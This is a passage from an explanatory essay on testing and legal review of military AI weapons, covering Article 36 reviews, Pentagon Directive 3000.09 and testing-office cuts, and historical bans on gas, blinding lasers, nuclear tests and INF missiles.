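### Is today's military AI too narrow for this?

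Sceptics can fairly reply that hardly any military AI resembles an atomic bomb. Most of it does one narrow job, and the damage from a failure stays local. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank may kill the driver, which is terrible, but it will not destroy the district. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have studied the dangers of AI in nuclear command, write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks) that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to work such as planning and intelligence analysis.

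Governments have also shown some caution. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check it. The agreement also covers only two of the nuclear powers. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion between former American officials, argues that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but that Russia does.

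NotPetya partly supports the sceptics' view. Axios reported an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. It is unclear whether that figure refers to money or infected machines, but either way most of the harm seems to have stayed in the country under attack, although the malware also closed ports on other continents.

Sceptics may also object that the 100,000 deaths in the example are invented, and that anyone can make a tiny risk look intolerable by imagining a bigger disaster. The title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) refers to the principle that the larger a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be to justify concern. The paper considers this objection to the principle and replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. That may be a good answer for AI in general, but those probabilities are little guide to the risk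 from any particular weapon.

It is more useful to ask how the weapon could cause so many deaths. Engineers can calculate the most damage a weapon could do, even though they often cannot calculate how likely it is to fail. Twenty drones with one small warhead each cannot kill 100,000 people, whatever their software does. Most AI weapons in use today have a similarly low limit on the damage they can do, and the sceptics are largely right about these weapons.

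However, the most harm a failure could do grows with the scale of use, even if the software remains narrow. Lavender had a single job, but it may well have marked thousands of people by mistake. An army that learned from its failures with 20 drones could not safely keep learning that way with 20,000.

For some systems, nobody can calculate the maximum damage. The damage from a cyber agent depends on which computers turn out to be connected, and the damage from bad nuclear advice depends on what an enemy does next. A history of only local failures is weak evidence about either, since the swarm in the example would also have a clean record after 30 uses.

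## What must a state do before it uses a new weapon?

A state that has joined the treaty requiring legal reviews of new weapons would have to review the huge swarm in the last example before using it. Its reviewers would ask the same question about the swarm as about a drone with one small warhead, and the treaty does not require more tests for the swarm, even though it could kill 100,000 people. Stricter requirements come mainly from states' own rules, which a government in a hurry can relax.

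### The Article 36 review

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state must determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. The Protocol, adopted in 1977, supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war. Article 36 applies during the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. A weapon counts as new if the state has not had it before, so a drone bought abroad for the first time needs a review too. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds that reviewers must consider how the state will use the weapon as well as the weapon itself.

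A reviewer, usually a lawyer, checks whether any treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban poison and blinding lasers. If none does, the reviewer asks whether the weapon's normal use would cause fighters needless suffering, and whether its users could aim it at a military target and limit its effects. A weapon that fails any of these checks is unlawful to use anywhere. Most AI weapons will pass, because some uses of them would be lawful. A reviewer would approve even a drone that mistakes one tractor in fifty for a tank, perhaps on condition that nobody flies it over farmland at harvest time.

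Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that such conditions are a large part of what a review is for, because commanders learn from them how they may lawfully use a complicated weapon. A condition against firing into towns would have applied directly to the missile that very probably hit Lamerd. But the reviewer can set a sensible condition only if somebody has measured how the weapon behaves, and Article 36 doesn't specify how much measurement is enough. Buchan expects reviewers to understand the test results, the training of the software and the likely effects, but a lawyer could still sign off a review after seeing little more than the manufacturer's brochure.

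The treaty also lets each state choose who carries out the review, which can be a standing committee, a single official or even a commander in the field. Buchan doubts that a commander could properly review AI, since the necessary engineers are unlikely to be at the front. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) compares AI with cyber weapons to examine another difficulty, which is deciding when a system that keeps learning needs a new review. A Ukrainian drone, for example, may have changed so much since last winter that a review of that version no longer describes it.

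States don't have to publish their reviews. During the negotiations in the 1970s, some governments proposed an international body to judge new weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series*. The proposal got little support, and the negotiators left each state to review its own weapons. As a result, outsiders usually can't tell whether a review was careful or whether it took place at all.

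More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 known to review new weapons, though others may do so without disclosing it. Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and the United States, the states that fought in the Gaza, Kashmir and Iran cases described earlier, have not joined. The United States and Israel review new weapons anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law.

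The ICRC also argues that the Geneva Conventions, which every state has accepted, require these states to check their weapons. The Conventions oblige their parties "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law, and an army can hardly do that without knowing whether its weapons are lawful. Buchan accepts that this argument requires a state to check a weapon against humanitarian law before fielding it, but not to start during development or consider other branches of international law. This narrower duty would still cover a battlefield trial, because a trial uses the weapon in real fighting.

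Ukraine and Russia are both bound by Article 36. Its words "study" and "development" seem broad enough to cover a foreign company's trial with a Ukrainian unit, so Ukraine probably must review the product even if it never buys it. The company's own government may have no such duty, because Article 36 binds states. If a British start-up develops drone software with its own money and sends it to Ukraine, Britain has not obviously studied or acquired a weapon.

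### Attacking without knowing the error rate

A weapon that has passed its review can still be unlawful to use in a particular attack. Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to take precautions when choosing a weapon, and Article 51 forbids attacks with a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a reference work from the NATO-affiliated centre CCDCOE, records Germany's position that weapon reviews complement the duty to take precautions.

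Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition truck parked near a field where people are working. An attack on the wrong target would kill about two of them. The commander has a proven missile that goes to the wrong target 2 per cent of the time, and a new drone that has made no mistakes in ten attacks on a test range. Ten attacks are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 26 per cent. The missile's expected toll is 0.04 deaths, while the drone's might be lower or might be as high as 0.52, thirteen times as many. If the missile would destroy the truck just as well, choosing the drone to see how it performs is very hard to reconcile with Article 57. The same choice would be unobjectionable if the truck were on an empty road.

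A commander who has the new drone but no missile may well be allowed to use the drone if the position is about to fall. Many states understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible at the time, given the circumstances, including military needs. The rules on proportionality and on weapons with uncontrollable effects still apply. If the truck will be there for a week, the commander could wait until the workers have gone home, or send the drone back to the test range in the meantime.

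An army can also take an avoidable risk without anyone in it breaking the duty of precautions, because the people who use a weapon may not know that it is untested. Judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. Suppose a procurement official skips a drone's tests, and a commander later uses the drone believing that they were done. The commander may have acted reasonably on the information available, and the official planned no attack, so neither need have broken the duty. Reviewers ought to close this gap, which is another reason it matters that so few states seem to have any.

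### Is a battlefield trial a human experiment?

Critics could argue more broadly that an army should not be allowed to test an unproven weapon on people who never agreed to it, just as doctors may not test an unproven drug on people without their consent.

The best-known statement of the medical rule is the Nuremberg Code, a list of ten conditions for a permissible experiment. American judges at Nuremberg set it out in August 1947, when they convicted 16 of 23 Nazi doctors and officials, many of them for experiments on camp prisoners. It begins by calling the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The Code is not a treaty, but later law took up its central idea. The Geneva Conventions forbid medical or scientific experiments on prisoners of war, and on civilians in an enemy's hands, unless the person's own medical treatment requires it.

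Some weapon tests plainly fall under this ban. According to the indictment at Nuremberg, guards in 1944 shot prisoners with poisoned bullets to see how fast the poison killed them.

Enemy fighters at the front are in a different legal position because they are not in the attacker's power, and the law of war permits killing them without their consent. A rule requiring their consent would forbid using a proven rifle as well as an experimental one. If lack of consent ruled out battlefield trials, it would also rule out fighting, and few opponents of such trials are calling for an end to fighting.

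The ban on human experiments usually doesn't cover civilians near the target either, although the case for covering them is stronger because nobody may aim at them. They are usually outside the attacker's power, and they aren't subjects of the trial in the medical sense, because the army is measuring the drone. If the drone kills them, the legal question is whether the attack was discriminate and proportionate. Residents of occupied territory, however, are in the occupier's power, so an occupier that tried a weapon there to study its effects on them would break the ban.

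Human rights law also protects people who are not captives. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids medical or scientific experimentation on anyone "without his free consent", and states may not suspend this rule in an emergency. The covenant protects people under a state's jurisdiction, so it could in principle help a Ukrainian family living near a site where Ukraine tests a drone. But the family would have to show that the drone test was an experiment on them, and most lawyers would probably say it was not.

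So the claim that battlefield trials are unlawful human experiments fails in most cases. The Nuremberg Code is more useful as a model, because several of its conditions don't depend on consent. Under the Code, an experiment should seek results that no other method can provide and build on earlier tests. The person in charge must be ready to stop it if continuing looks likely to injure or kill the subject. An army could already apply similar conditions to bystanders in a weapon trial.

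### A pill before a gas attack

Soldiers who use an unproven weapon are under their own army's control, so their consent is easier to discuss. In practice they give no consent, because they are under orders. The United States faced this problem with a pill during the Gulf War.

Pyridostigmine bromide is an old treatment for a muscle disease. Taken before an attack, it improves the chance of surviving soman, a nerve agent, if the victim receives antidotes afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it for that purpose, partly because nobody could ethically expose volunteers to lethal doses of soman. Giving it to soldiers therefore normally required their informed consent. The Pentagon argued that a soldier who refused the pill could endanger the whole unit. In December 1990 the FDA issued a rule that let it waive the consent requirement when getting consent in combat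 was not feasible, and it soon granted a waiver for pyridostigmine. About 250,000 American troops took at least some of the pills.

A soldier sued under the name John Doe. A federal judge rejected the claim, partly because the purpose of giving the drug was military rather than scientific, and an appeals court also ruled for the government. The judge's distinction resembles the one used here between a combat debut and a trial, and it has the same weakness, because the Pentagon's purpose did not change the risk to the person taking the pill.

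The FDA had granted the waiver on conditions, including that the military inform the troops, and later found that the military had not properly met them. Poor records then made it harder to investigate veterans' illnesses. An Institute of Medicine review found too little evidence to decide whether the pills were linked to those illnesses, but in 2008 a scientific panel advising the government concluded that they were. In 1998 Congress gave the President alone the power to waive consent.

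A soldier ordered to drive a vehicle with unproven software has no such protection, though the software may be the more dangerous of the two. Requiring each soldier's consent would be a poor remedy, because a conscript who can refuse only in theory has not really agreed. The safeguards that Gulf War troops should have had would help more: a clear warning about what is unknown, a record of who was exposed, and a required signature from a senior official.

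### Rifles that jammed

American law on testing weapons grew out of failures that harmed the army's own troops. In the mid-1960s the US Army sent a new rifle, the M16, to Vietnam. The Army had changed the gunpowder in the cartridges, which made the rifle fire faster and jam more often, and many units had too few cleaning kits. For a time the Army let the manufacturer use the original powder in the tests each batch of rifles had to pass, while the troops received the new powder. Some men died beside rifles they had been trying to clear. In 1967 a House subcommittee said the Army's failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence".

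The rifle had gone through many tests, but people who wanted it to pass had controlled the conditions. By the early 1980s a bipartisan group of lawmakers believed that this was a general problem, and that the armed services were judging their own weapons. In 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation over the Pentagon's objections. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's approval, and the office is outside the Army, Navy and Air Force. In 1985, the year the first Director took office, the Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on which it had spent about $1.8 billion, after realistic tests showed that it added little.

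The testing statutes described earlier restrict full-rate production more than they restrict use. That made sense for tanks and aircraft, which matter little until an army has many of them, but a few copies of an AI agent can matter a great deal, and making more doesn't require a factory. The other large gap is the Pentagon's "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast track for prototypes and nearly finished products. Military Times reports that this track falls outside the Director's formal mandate, and staff in the office have warned that the services could use it to avoid legally required tests.

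### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense has a separate policy for autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Its testing requirements apply to every purchasing route, including the fast ones. Testers must show that the system works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must look for unexpected behaviour. They must also test any changes made after the initial operational test, to make sure that safety features still work.

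The directive also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design and the plans for testing. Before fielding, a slightly different group checks the results, the training and the legal review. They must judge whether the testing is adequate given the harm an unintended attack could do, so the directive requires more evidence for a swarm than for a single drone, though it sets no numerical standard.

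| System | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| A drone that chooses and attacks tanks by itself | Testing and two senior approvals |
| The same drone, built so that a person must pick each target | Testing, but no senior approval |
| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a base | Testing, but no senior approval |
| An AI agent that attacks computer networks | Nothing, because cyber capabilities are exempt |
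| Software that proposes targets to staff | Probably nothing, unless it counts as part of a weapon system |

Several of the systems with the least predictable effects are therefore outside the policy. The first two rows can also be hard to tell apart. An operator may choose "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a target, but not a type of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack such a formation, where the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether a person still chose the targets.

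The directive does not specifically exempt battlefield trials. It defines fielding as putting a weapon, including a prototype, into operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". Attacking a real enemy is better read as operational use, whatever else the army hopes to gain from it, although a programme manager might call a first combat mission an experiment and claim that it needed no approval.

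However, the deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing duties or the separate legal review, so formally those still apply. A provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI policy, requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees of any waiver within 30 days. The notice may include a classified annex.

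Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the current version for keeping these waivers and leaving key terms unclear. Breaking Defense (2023) found experts who liked it better, because it turned a vague process into one that officials could follow, though it imposed no major new limits. Neither side has much evidence of how the reviews work. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, so the public doesn't know how many weapons it has approved or refused.

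*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from NOTUS, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is misleading, because the directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and lets officials approve weapons that choose their own targets.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. A secretary of defense can currently rewrite the directive without asking Congress, but a Senate committee has voted to write the review process and testing criteria into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous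 Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses.

Following the policy also requires staff. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, not all of them weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty. The division that teaches staff the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts.

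### The cuts of May 2025

The directive gives DOT&E much of the work of setting standards and checking results. On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the 126 had been filled. The order removed all but one of the office's senior executives and ended its contractor support within seven days. By September 2025 the number of positions had risen to 45.

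GAO reviewed the effects and reported on 30 June 2026 that the list of programmes under the office's oversight had fallen from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. (Breaking Defense reports instead that the list stood at 173 in May 2025 and then lost 90 more. GAO's version fits better, since the fall from 265 to 173 is already a loss of 92.) Some programmes left the list for good reasons, such as completing their tests or being cancelled. Others left because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

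The office closed two directorates, one for space and missile defence and one for emerging technologies, but built up new units for cyber and space. Staff told GAO that the office had gaps in expertise, including in electronic warfare, which matters because jamming greatly affects drones. In 2024 the office had received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of the fast track, but in early 2026 it still did not oversee most programmes there.

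GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". It did not identify a weapon that had reached them in that state, but having fewer testers would make such a case harder to find. GAO made no formal recommendations, but asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of the fast track. Congress had also told the testing office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected its testing, and in May 2026 that report was overdue.

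### The case for speed

Hegseth defended the cuts, saying they removed functions that were redundant or not required by law, and expected them to save $300 million a year. He may be partly right about the redundancy, since an office with 126 posts can duplicate work that the services already do. He made his larger argument in a speech in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he would rather waste money on some bad weapons than have troops face an enemy without good ones.

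This is persuasive when money is the main thing at stake. If the Army buys a cheap drone that turns out not to fly, it loses some money. But if nobody notices the fault until a unit depends on the drone, the fault endangers soldiers. Independent testers are there to find it before then. A faster programme needs them more than a slow one does, because everybody else has less time to find the fault.

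Hegseth's memo on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September 2026, is easier to defend. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its main terms. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials will give temporary approval while others complete the paperwork. (The Pentagon later issued a corrected copy, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported.)

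Troops under attack from drones have good reason to want all this. The ten days begin only when the lawyers have their information, and may be plenty for a jammer much like the last one. They could be very short for an interceptor that chooses its own targets near an airport. Under the memo, commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and officials must give a signed, written explanation for every refusal. If approvals don't need an equally full explanation, officials will come to favor approval.

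In October, two Pentagon officials went further in a letter setting out their plan for autonomous systems, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." Armies have always dropped weapons that failed in war, and ignoring such evidence would be foolish. But the plan gives companies another reason to get their products into combat early, and commanders who choose a product partly to see how it performs there are running a battlefield trial.

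### How Britain differs

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so unlike the United States it accepts Article 36 as a legal obligation. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) surveyed nine countries by questionnaire, including Britain. Military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre carry out Britain's reviews and advise at several points while a weapon is being developed or bought. They do not publish their conclusions.

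The ministry issued an AI policy in November 2024 that calls for "appropriate human oversight". The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, compares this with the American phrase about human judgment. A commander can't tell from either phrase how much is appropriate, and it would be hard to prove that an army had violated either one.

The countries differ more in what outsiders can find out. Britain has no close counterpart to DOT&E, which must by law tell Congress whether a weapon works. British auditors examine large defence programmes, but they concentrate on cost and delay. Even after the cuts, DOT&E told the public about the Precision Strike Missile's missing jamming tests. British taxpayers have helped pay for that missile, but they have to get such information from the Americans.

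## Have treaties ever stopped the trying-out of weapons?

A government in a hurry can drop its own testing rules, but a treaty is harder to drop because other governments may then drop it too. Since 1899, states have agreed not to test certain weapons, not to own them, or not to use them in war. Some of these agreements have kept a weapon off the battlefield for decades, but an early one, on poison gas, failed in the First World War.

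### Gas, from the Hague to Ethiopia

The Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* of 1899 prohibited its members from using projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread poisonous gas. No army had such shells yet. The American delegate, Alfred Mahan, cast the only vote against it. He argued in part that nobody had experimented enough to know whether gas shells would be decisive or needlessly cruel, which implied that states could ban a weapon only after somebody had tried it.

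The declaration's wording left gaps. Because it covered only projectiles, Germany released its chlorine at Ypres from cylinders and said that it had broken no rule. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of what makes weapon bans succeed, point out that Germany had fired shells filled with irritants at British and Russian troops before Ypres. Those shells also carried shrapnel or explosive, so Germany could claim that gas was not their sole purpose. The declaration would also lapse if a non-member joined the war, as the United States did in 1917, though both sides were already firing gas shells by then.

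The broken ban may still have mattered. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) asked why gas, out of countless new weapons, came to carry a moral stigma. Part of his answer, which appears in The American Legion's *The World's Red Line*, is that people condemned most weapons only when armies used them against civilians or the wounded, but condemned gas even when it killed soldiers, largely because a treaty had already banned gas shells. This is plausible but hard to prove, since gas was frightening enough to cause an outcry without a treaty.

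The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gap about projectiles by forbidding any use of poison gas in war, and it also banned the use of germ weapons. It let states go on making and testing both. Many governments also declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first, so for them the ban was only a promise not to use gas first.

Italy broke that promise in Ethiopia. Both countries had joined the protocol, but from December 1935 Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers, who had no gas of their own and hardly any protection. The League of Nations imposed sanctions that left out oil, and lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

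In the Second World War, by contrast, the main powers each held tens of thousands of tons of gas but hardly used it in battle, though Japan used some against China. Scharre and Lamberth think the armies had learned since 1915 that gas would not decide a battle and that the enemy would reply with gas. If so, the trials of the First World War helped to make the later restraint possible, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to end such trials. But the armies could have learned much of this on a test range, including how well a mask protects a soldier.

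The ban survived the breaches. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, states came together after each breach to renew their commitment, and the protocol gradually became customary law that binds everyone.

### Giving up the whole weapon

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 go further and forbid states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. A government that wanted to try out a new nerve gas in war would have to break the chemical treaty years earlier, when it began work on the gas, which would give other states a chance to find out before the gas killed anyone.

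A treaty has a chance of stopping the trying-out of weapons only if someone checks that its members comply. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while building up a huge secret programme that continued into the 1990s. Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention had verified the destruction of 99 per cent of members' declared stocks by 2022, and the United States destroyed the last of its own in 2023.

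The chemical convention has not stopped the use of undeclared stocks. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes, but Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using gas. They also dropped barrels of chlorine, which every country with an industry needs for purposes such as cleaning water. Under the convention, the legality of such chemicals depends on their purpose, so chlorine is allowed in a waterworks but banned in a barrel bomb. This rule is sensible for a material with many legitimate uses, but it means that finding chlorine isn't enough to establish a breach.

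### Lasers that blind

States banned blinding lasers before any army is known to have used one in war. By the early 1990s several armies were working on lasers that could damage eyesight, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale. That October the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol against using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The US Army cancelled a laser meant to be mounted on soldiers' rifles.

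The protocol has no inspectors and doesn't forbid states to develop or test such lasers, but it has held for three decades. Scharre and Lamberth put this down to how little it costs. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy for a few moments, which is nearly as useful in a fight. (They add that it isn't obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed.)

The ban on blinding lasers is the best answer to Mahan, because it shows that states can give up a weapon before it has hurt anyone. But it is an easy case, because no government has faced defeat in a war it might have won with blinding lasers.

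### Bans on testing

In 1954 the unexpectedly powerful Castle Bravo nuclear test dropped radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The outcry helped start negotiations on a test ban.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other states could detect from far away. Underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes without inspecting the site. In the last round of talks, the Americans wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviets, who suspected spying, offered at most three. So the treaty still allowed underground tests, and each country carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty protected people from fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

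The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear test explosions. It has never entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most states have kept to the ban anyway. Since the treaty opened for signature, the only confirmed tests have been those by India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017.

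A worldwide network of sensors makes cheating on the nuclear test ban treaty risky, but the countries that had tested most also had little to lose from it. After more than a thousand explosions, the United States could rely on its records and computer models. A country without such records gives up much more. Any ban on trying out AI weapons would face the same complaint, that the armies with the most combat data would lose the least.

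### The missile that stopped at 499 kilometres

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles within four years.

The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance it had flown in a test. A missile with enough fuel for 600 kilometres was therefore legal as long as nobody flew it past the limit. The US Army kept to this rule when it began to develop the Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) in 2016, and the missile's official range was 499 kilometres, according to Defense One's *The US Just Launched a Long-Outlawed Missile. Welcome to the Post-INF World* (2019).

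In July 2014 the United States had already accused Russia of violating the treaty by developing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729. American intelligence later said that Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles not meant for use on land. Russia then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, according to the American account. Russia denied that the missile could fly farther than the treaty allowed.

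Roque (2019) reported in July that the US Army was already looking for places to fly the Precision Strike Missile beyond 499 kilometres. At first, the makers would probably only need to change the software. The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August. Sixteen days later, according to Janes, it launched a version of the Tomahawk from the ground, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres.

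The PrSM flew beyond its original design range in October 2021, according to *New U.S. Short-Range Missile Fired Against Iran* (Liang, 2026). American forces used it in Iran in February 2026. Lockheed Martin gives its range only as "499+ km", and the Army wants a later version that can fly more than 1,000 km.

DefenseScoop's *Precision Strike Missile, made possible by Trump’s treaty withdrawal, has combat debut* (2026) overstates the withdrawal's role by crediting it with the missile's existence. The Army designed the PrSM to fit within the treaty and would probably have fielded a version of it anyway. The treaty restricted how far a missile could fly but did not regulate where its pellets could land. Lamerd, where the missile very probably killed 21 people, is only about 300 kilometres from Bahrain and Qatar, so a version that obeyed the range limit could have reached the town from there.

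The end of the treaty made longer flights legal. It also showed that a test limit may do little to restrain a state that has prepared to exceed it. If a permitted weapon differs from a forbidden one mostly in software, a state can turn the first into the second in weeks.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the process of negotiation. The INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States stayed in for five years after accusing Russia of breaking it. But waiting probably did it little harm, because the treaty never covered missiles launched from ships and aircraft, of which the United States had plenty.

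### Two thousand tests and no second use

Since Nagasaki, governments have set off some 2,000 nuclear explosions, all outside war, partly because they could learn most of what they wanted on test sites. A bomb releases the same energy over a desert as over a city, and instruments on a range measure it better. Testers also put ships, houses, animals and their own soldiers near the explosions. In 1954 the Soviet army held an exercise with about 45,000 troops around a real nuclear explosion. An AI weapon is harder to test this way, because its performance depends much more on what the enemy does.

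Good test sites explain why nobody needed another trial, but not why leaders held back from using nuclear weapons in wars that were going badly. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning each side feared a nuclear reply. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, calls that account "either wrong or incomplete" and argues that leaders also came to see using nuclear weapons as something a decent country does not do.

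The argument rests mainly on cases in which nobody could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Price and Tannenwald point out in *Norms and Deterrence* that the United States had a near-monopoly on the bomb for about a decade. It didn't use the bomb in the Korean War, during crises over Berlin and the islands of Quemoy and Matsu off the coast of China, or to save the French army at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954. In 1991 it effectively ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iraq, which had none.

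Each of these cases has another possible explanation. The Soviet Union had the bomb from 1949 and might have struck American allies during the Korean War. In 1991 the United States was winning so easily that it did not need nuclear weapons. Price and Tannenwald themselves mention a shortage of bombs, doubts about their military effect, the opinion of allies, and chance.

Their evidence about which weapons people reject is more persuasive. The stigma covers small nuclear weapons as well as large ones, even though a small one may do less damage than a conventional air raid. Countries without nuclear weapons have also attacked countries that had them, as Argentina did when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Argentina's generals evidently did not expect Britain to respond with nuclear weapons.

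Deterrence was probably the main reason the United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons against each other. The taboo against using these weapons better explains why, since 1945, nuclear powers have not used them on countries that could not hit back. That taboo did not yet exist when the first bombs were dropped. Most Americans supported the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, and the stigma grew only after the far larger hydrogen bombs arrived. A new AI weapon would also start without a taboo to prevent its first use.

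### Which conditions matter?

Scharre and Lamberth sort the conditions for a successful ban into two groups. States must want the ban, which depends on how useful the weapon is to them and how horrible they think it is. The ban must also be workable, which depends on whether the line between what is banned and what is allowed is clear, whether armies can keep to it, whether anyone can check that they do, and how many states have to agree.

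A ban is clearly easier to achieve when the weapon has little military value, as with blinding lasers. But low value can't be the whole explanation, because the missiles that the INF Treaty abolished were valuable to both sides. Its role in the case of gas is disputed. Scharre and Lamberth think that armies gave up gas partly because it gained them little. Price and Tannenwald argue that soldiers never agreed it was of little use, and that it would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops in the caves of the Pacific islands. The United States did not use gas there, although it had no reason to fear a Japanese gas attack.

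The lack of any threat of retaliation explains most of the breaches. Italy gassed Ethiopians, Japan gassed Chinese troops and Assad gassed Syrians, none of whom could respond in kind. But armies have also refrained from using gas against enemies who couldn't retaliate, and not only in the Pacific islands. Price and Tannenwald list the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War and the French wars in Indochina and Algeria among other examples. They also ask why people dreaded gas attacks more than firebombing, which could kill far more. A state's fear of retaliation depends partly on what people already consider unacceptable.

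Treaties seem to hold much better when the rule is simple. The rule "no gas" survived the Second World War, while rules that let aircraft and submarines attack some targets but not others collapsed in both world wars. The declaration of 1899 failed partly because it banned only one way of delivering gas. "No AI" would be a poor rule, according to Scharre and Lamberth, because AI has no agreed definition and much of it does harmless work, such as predicting when an engine needs repair. They think states could agree only on limits for particular uses.

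But a clear ban isn't enough when a country fears invasion. In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth counted the complete ban on anti-personnel landmines as largely successful. Since then, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it because of the threat from Russia. Similarly, Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the rich in 1523, then let every male aged 16 or over have one when he went to war with France twenty years later. Japan's rulers kept gun production very low for 250 years, but they had almost no foreign enemies.

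Whether a promise is legally binding seems to matter surprisingly little. States broke the gas declaration, which was binding, but most states have kept to a nuclear test treaty that is not in force.

In an essay on the history website Bunk, Price attributes the restraint on using gas to moral argument, repeated agreements, some lucky timing and a long tradition of not using it. Governments can supply the arguments and the agreements, but a tradition of non-use takes decades, and a tradition of using AI-guided drones has already begun.

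### Inspection that reveals too much

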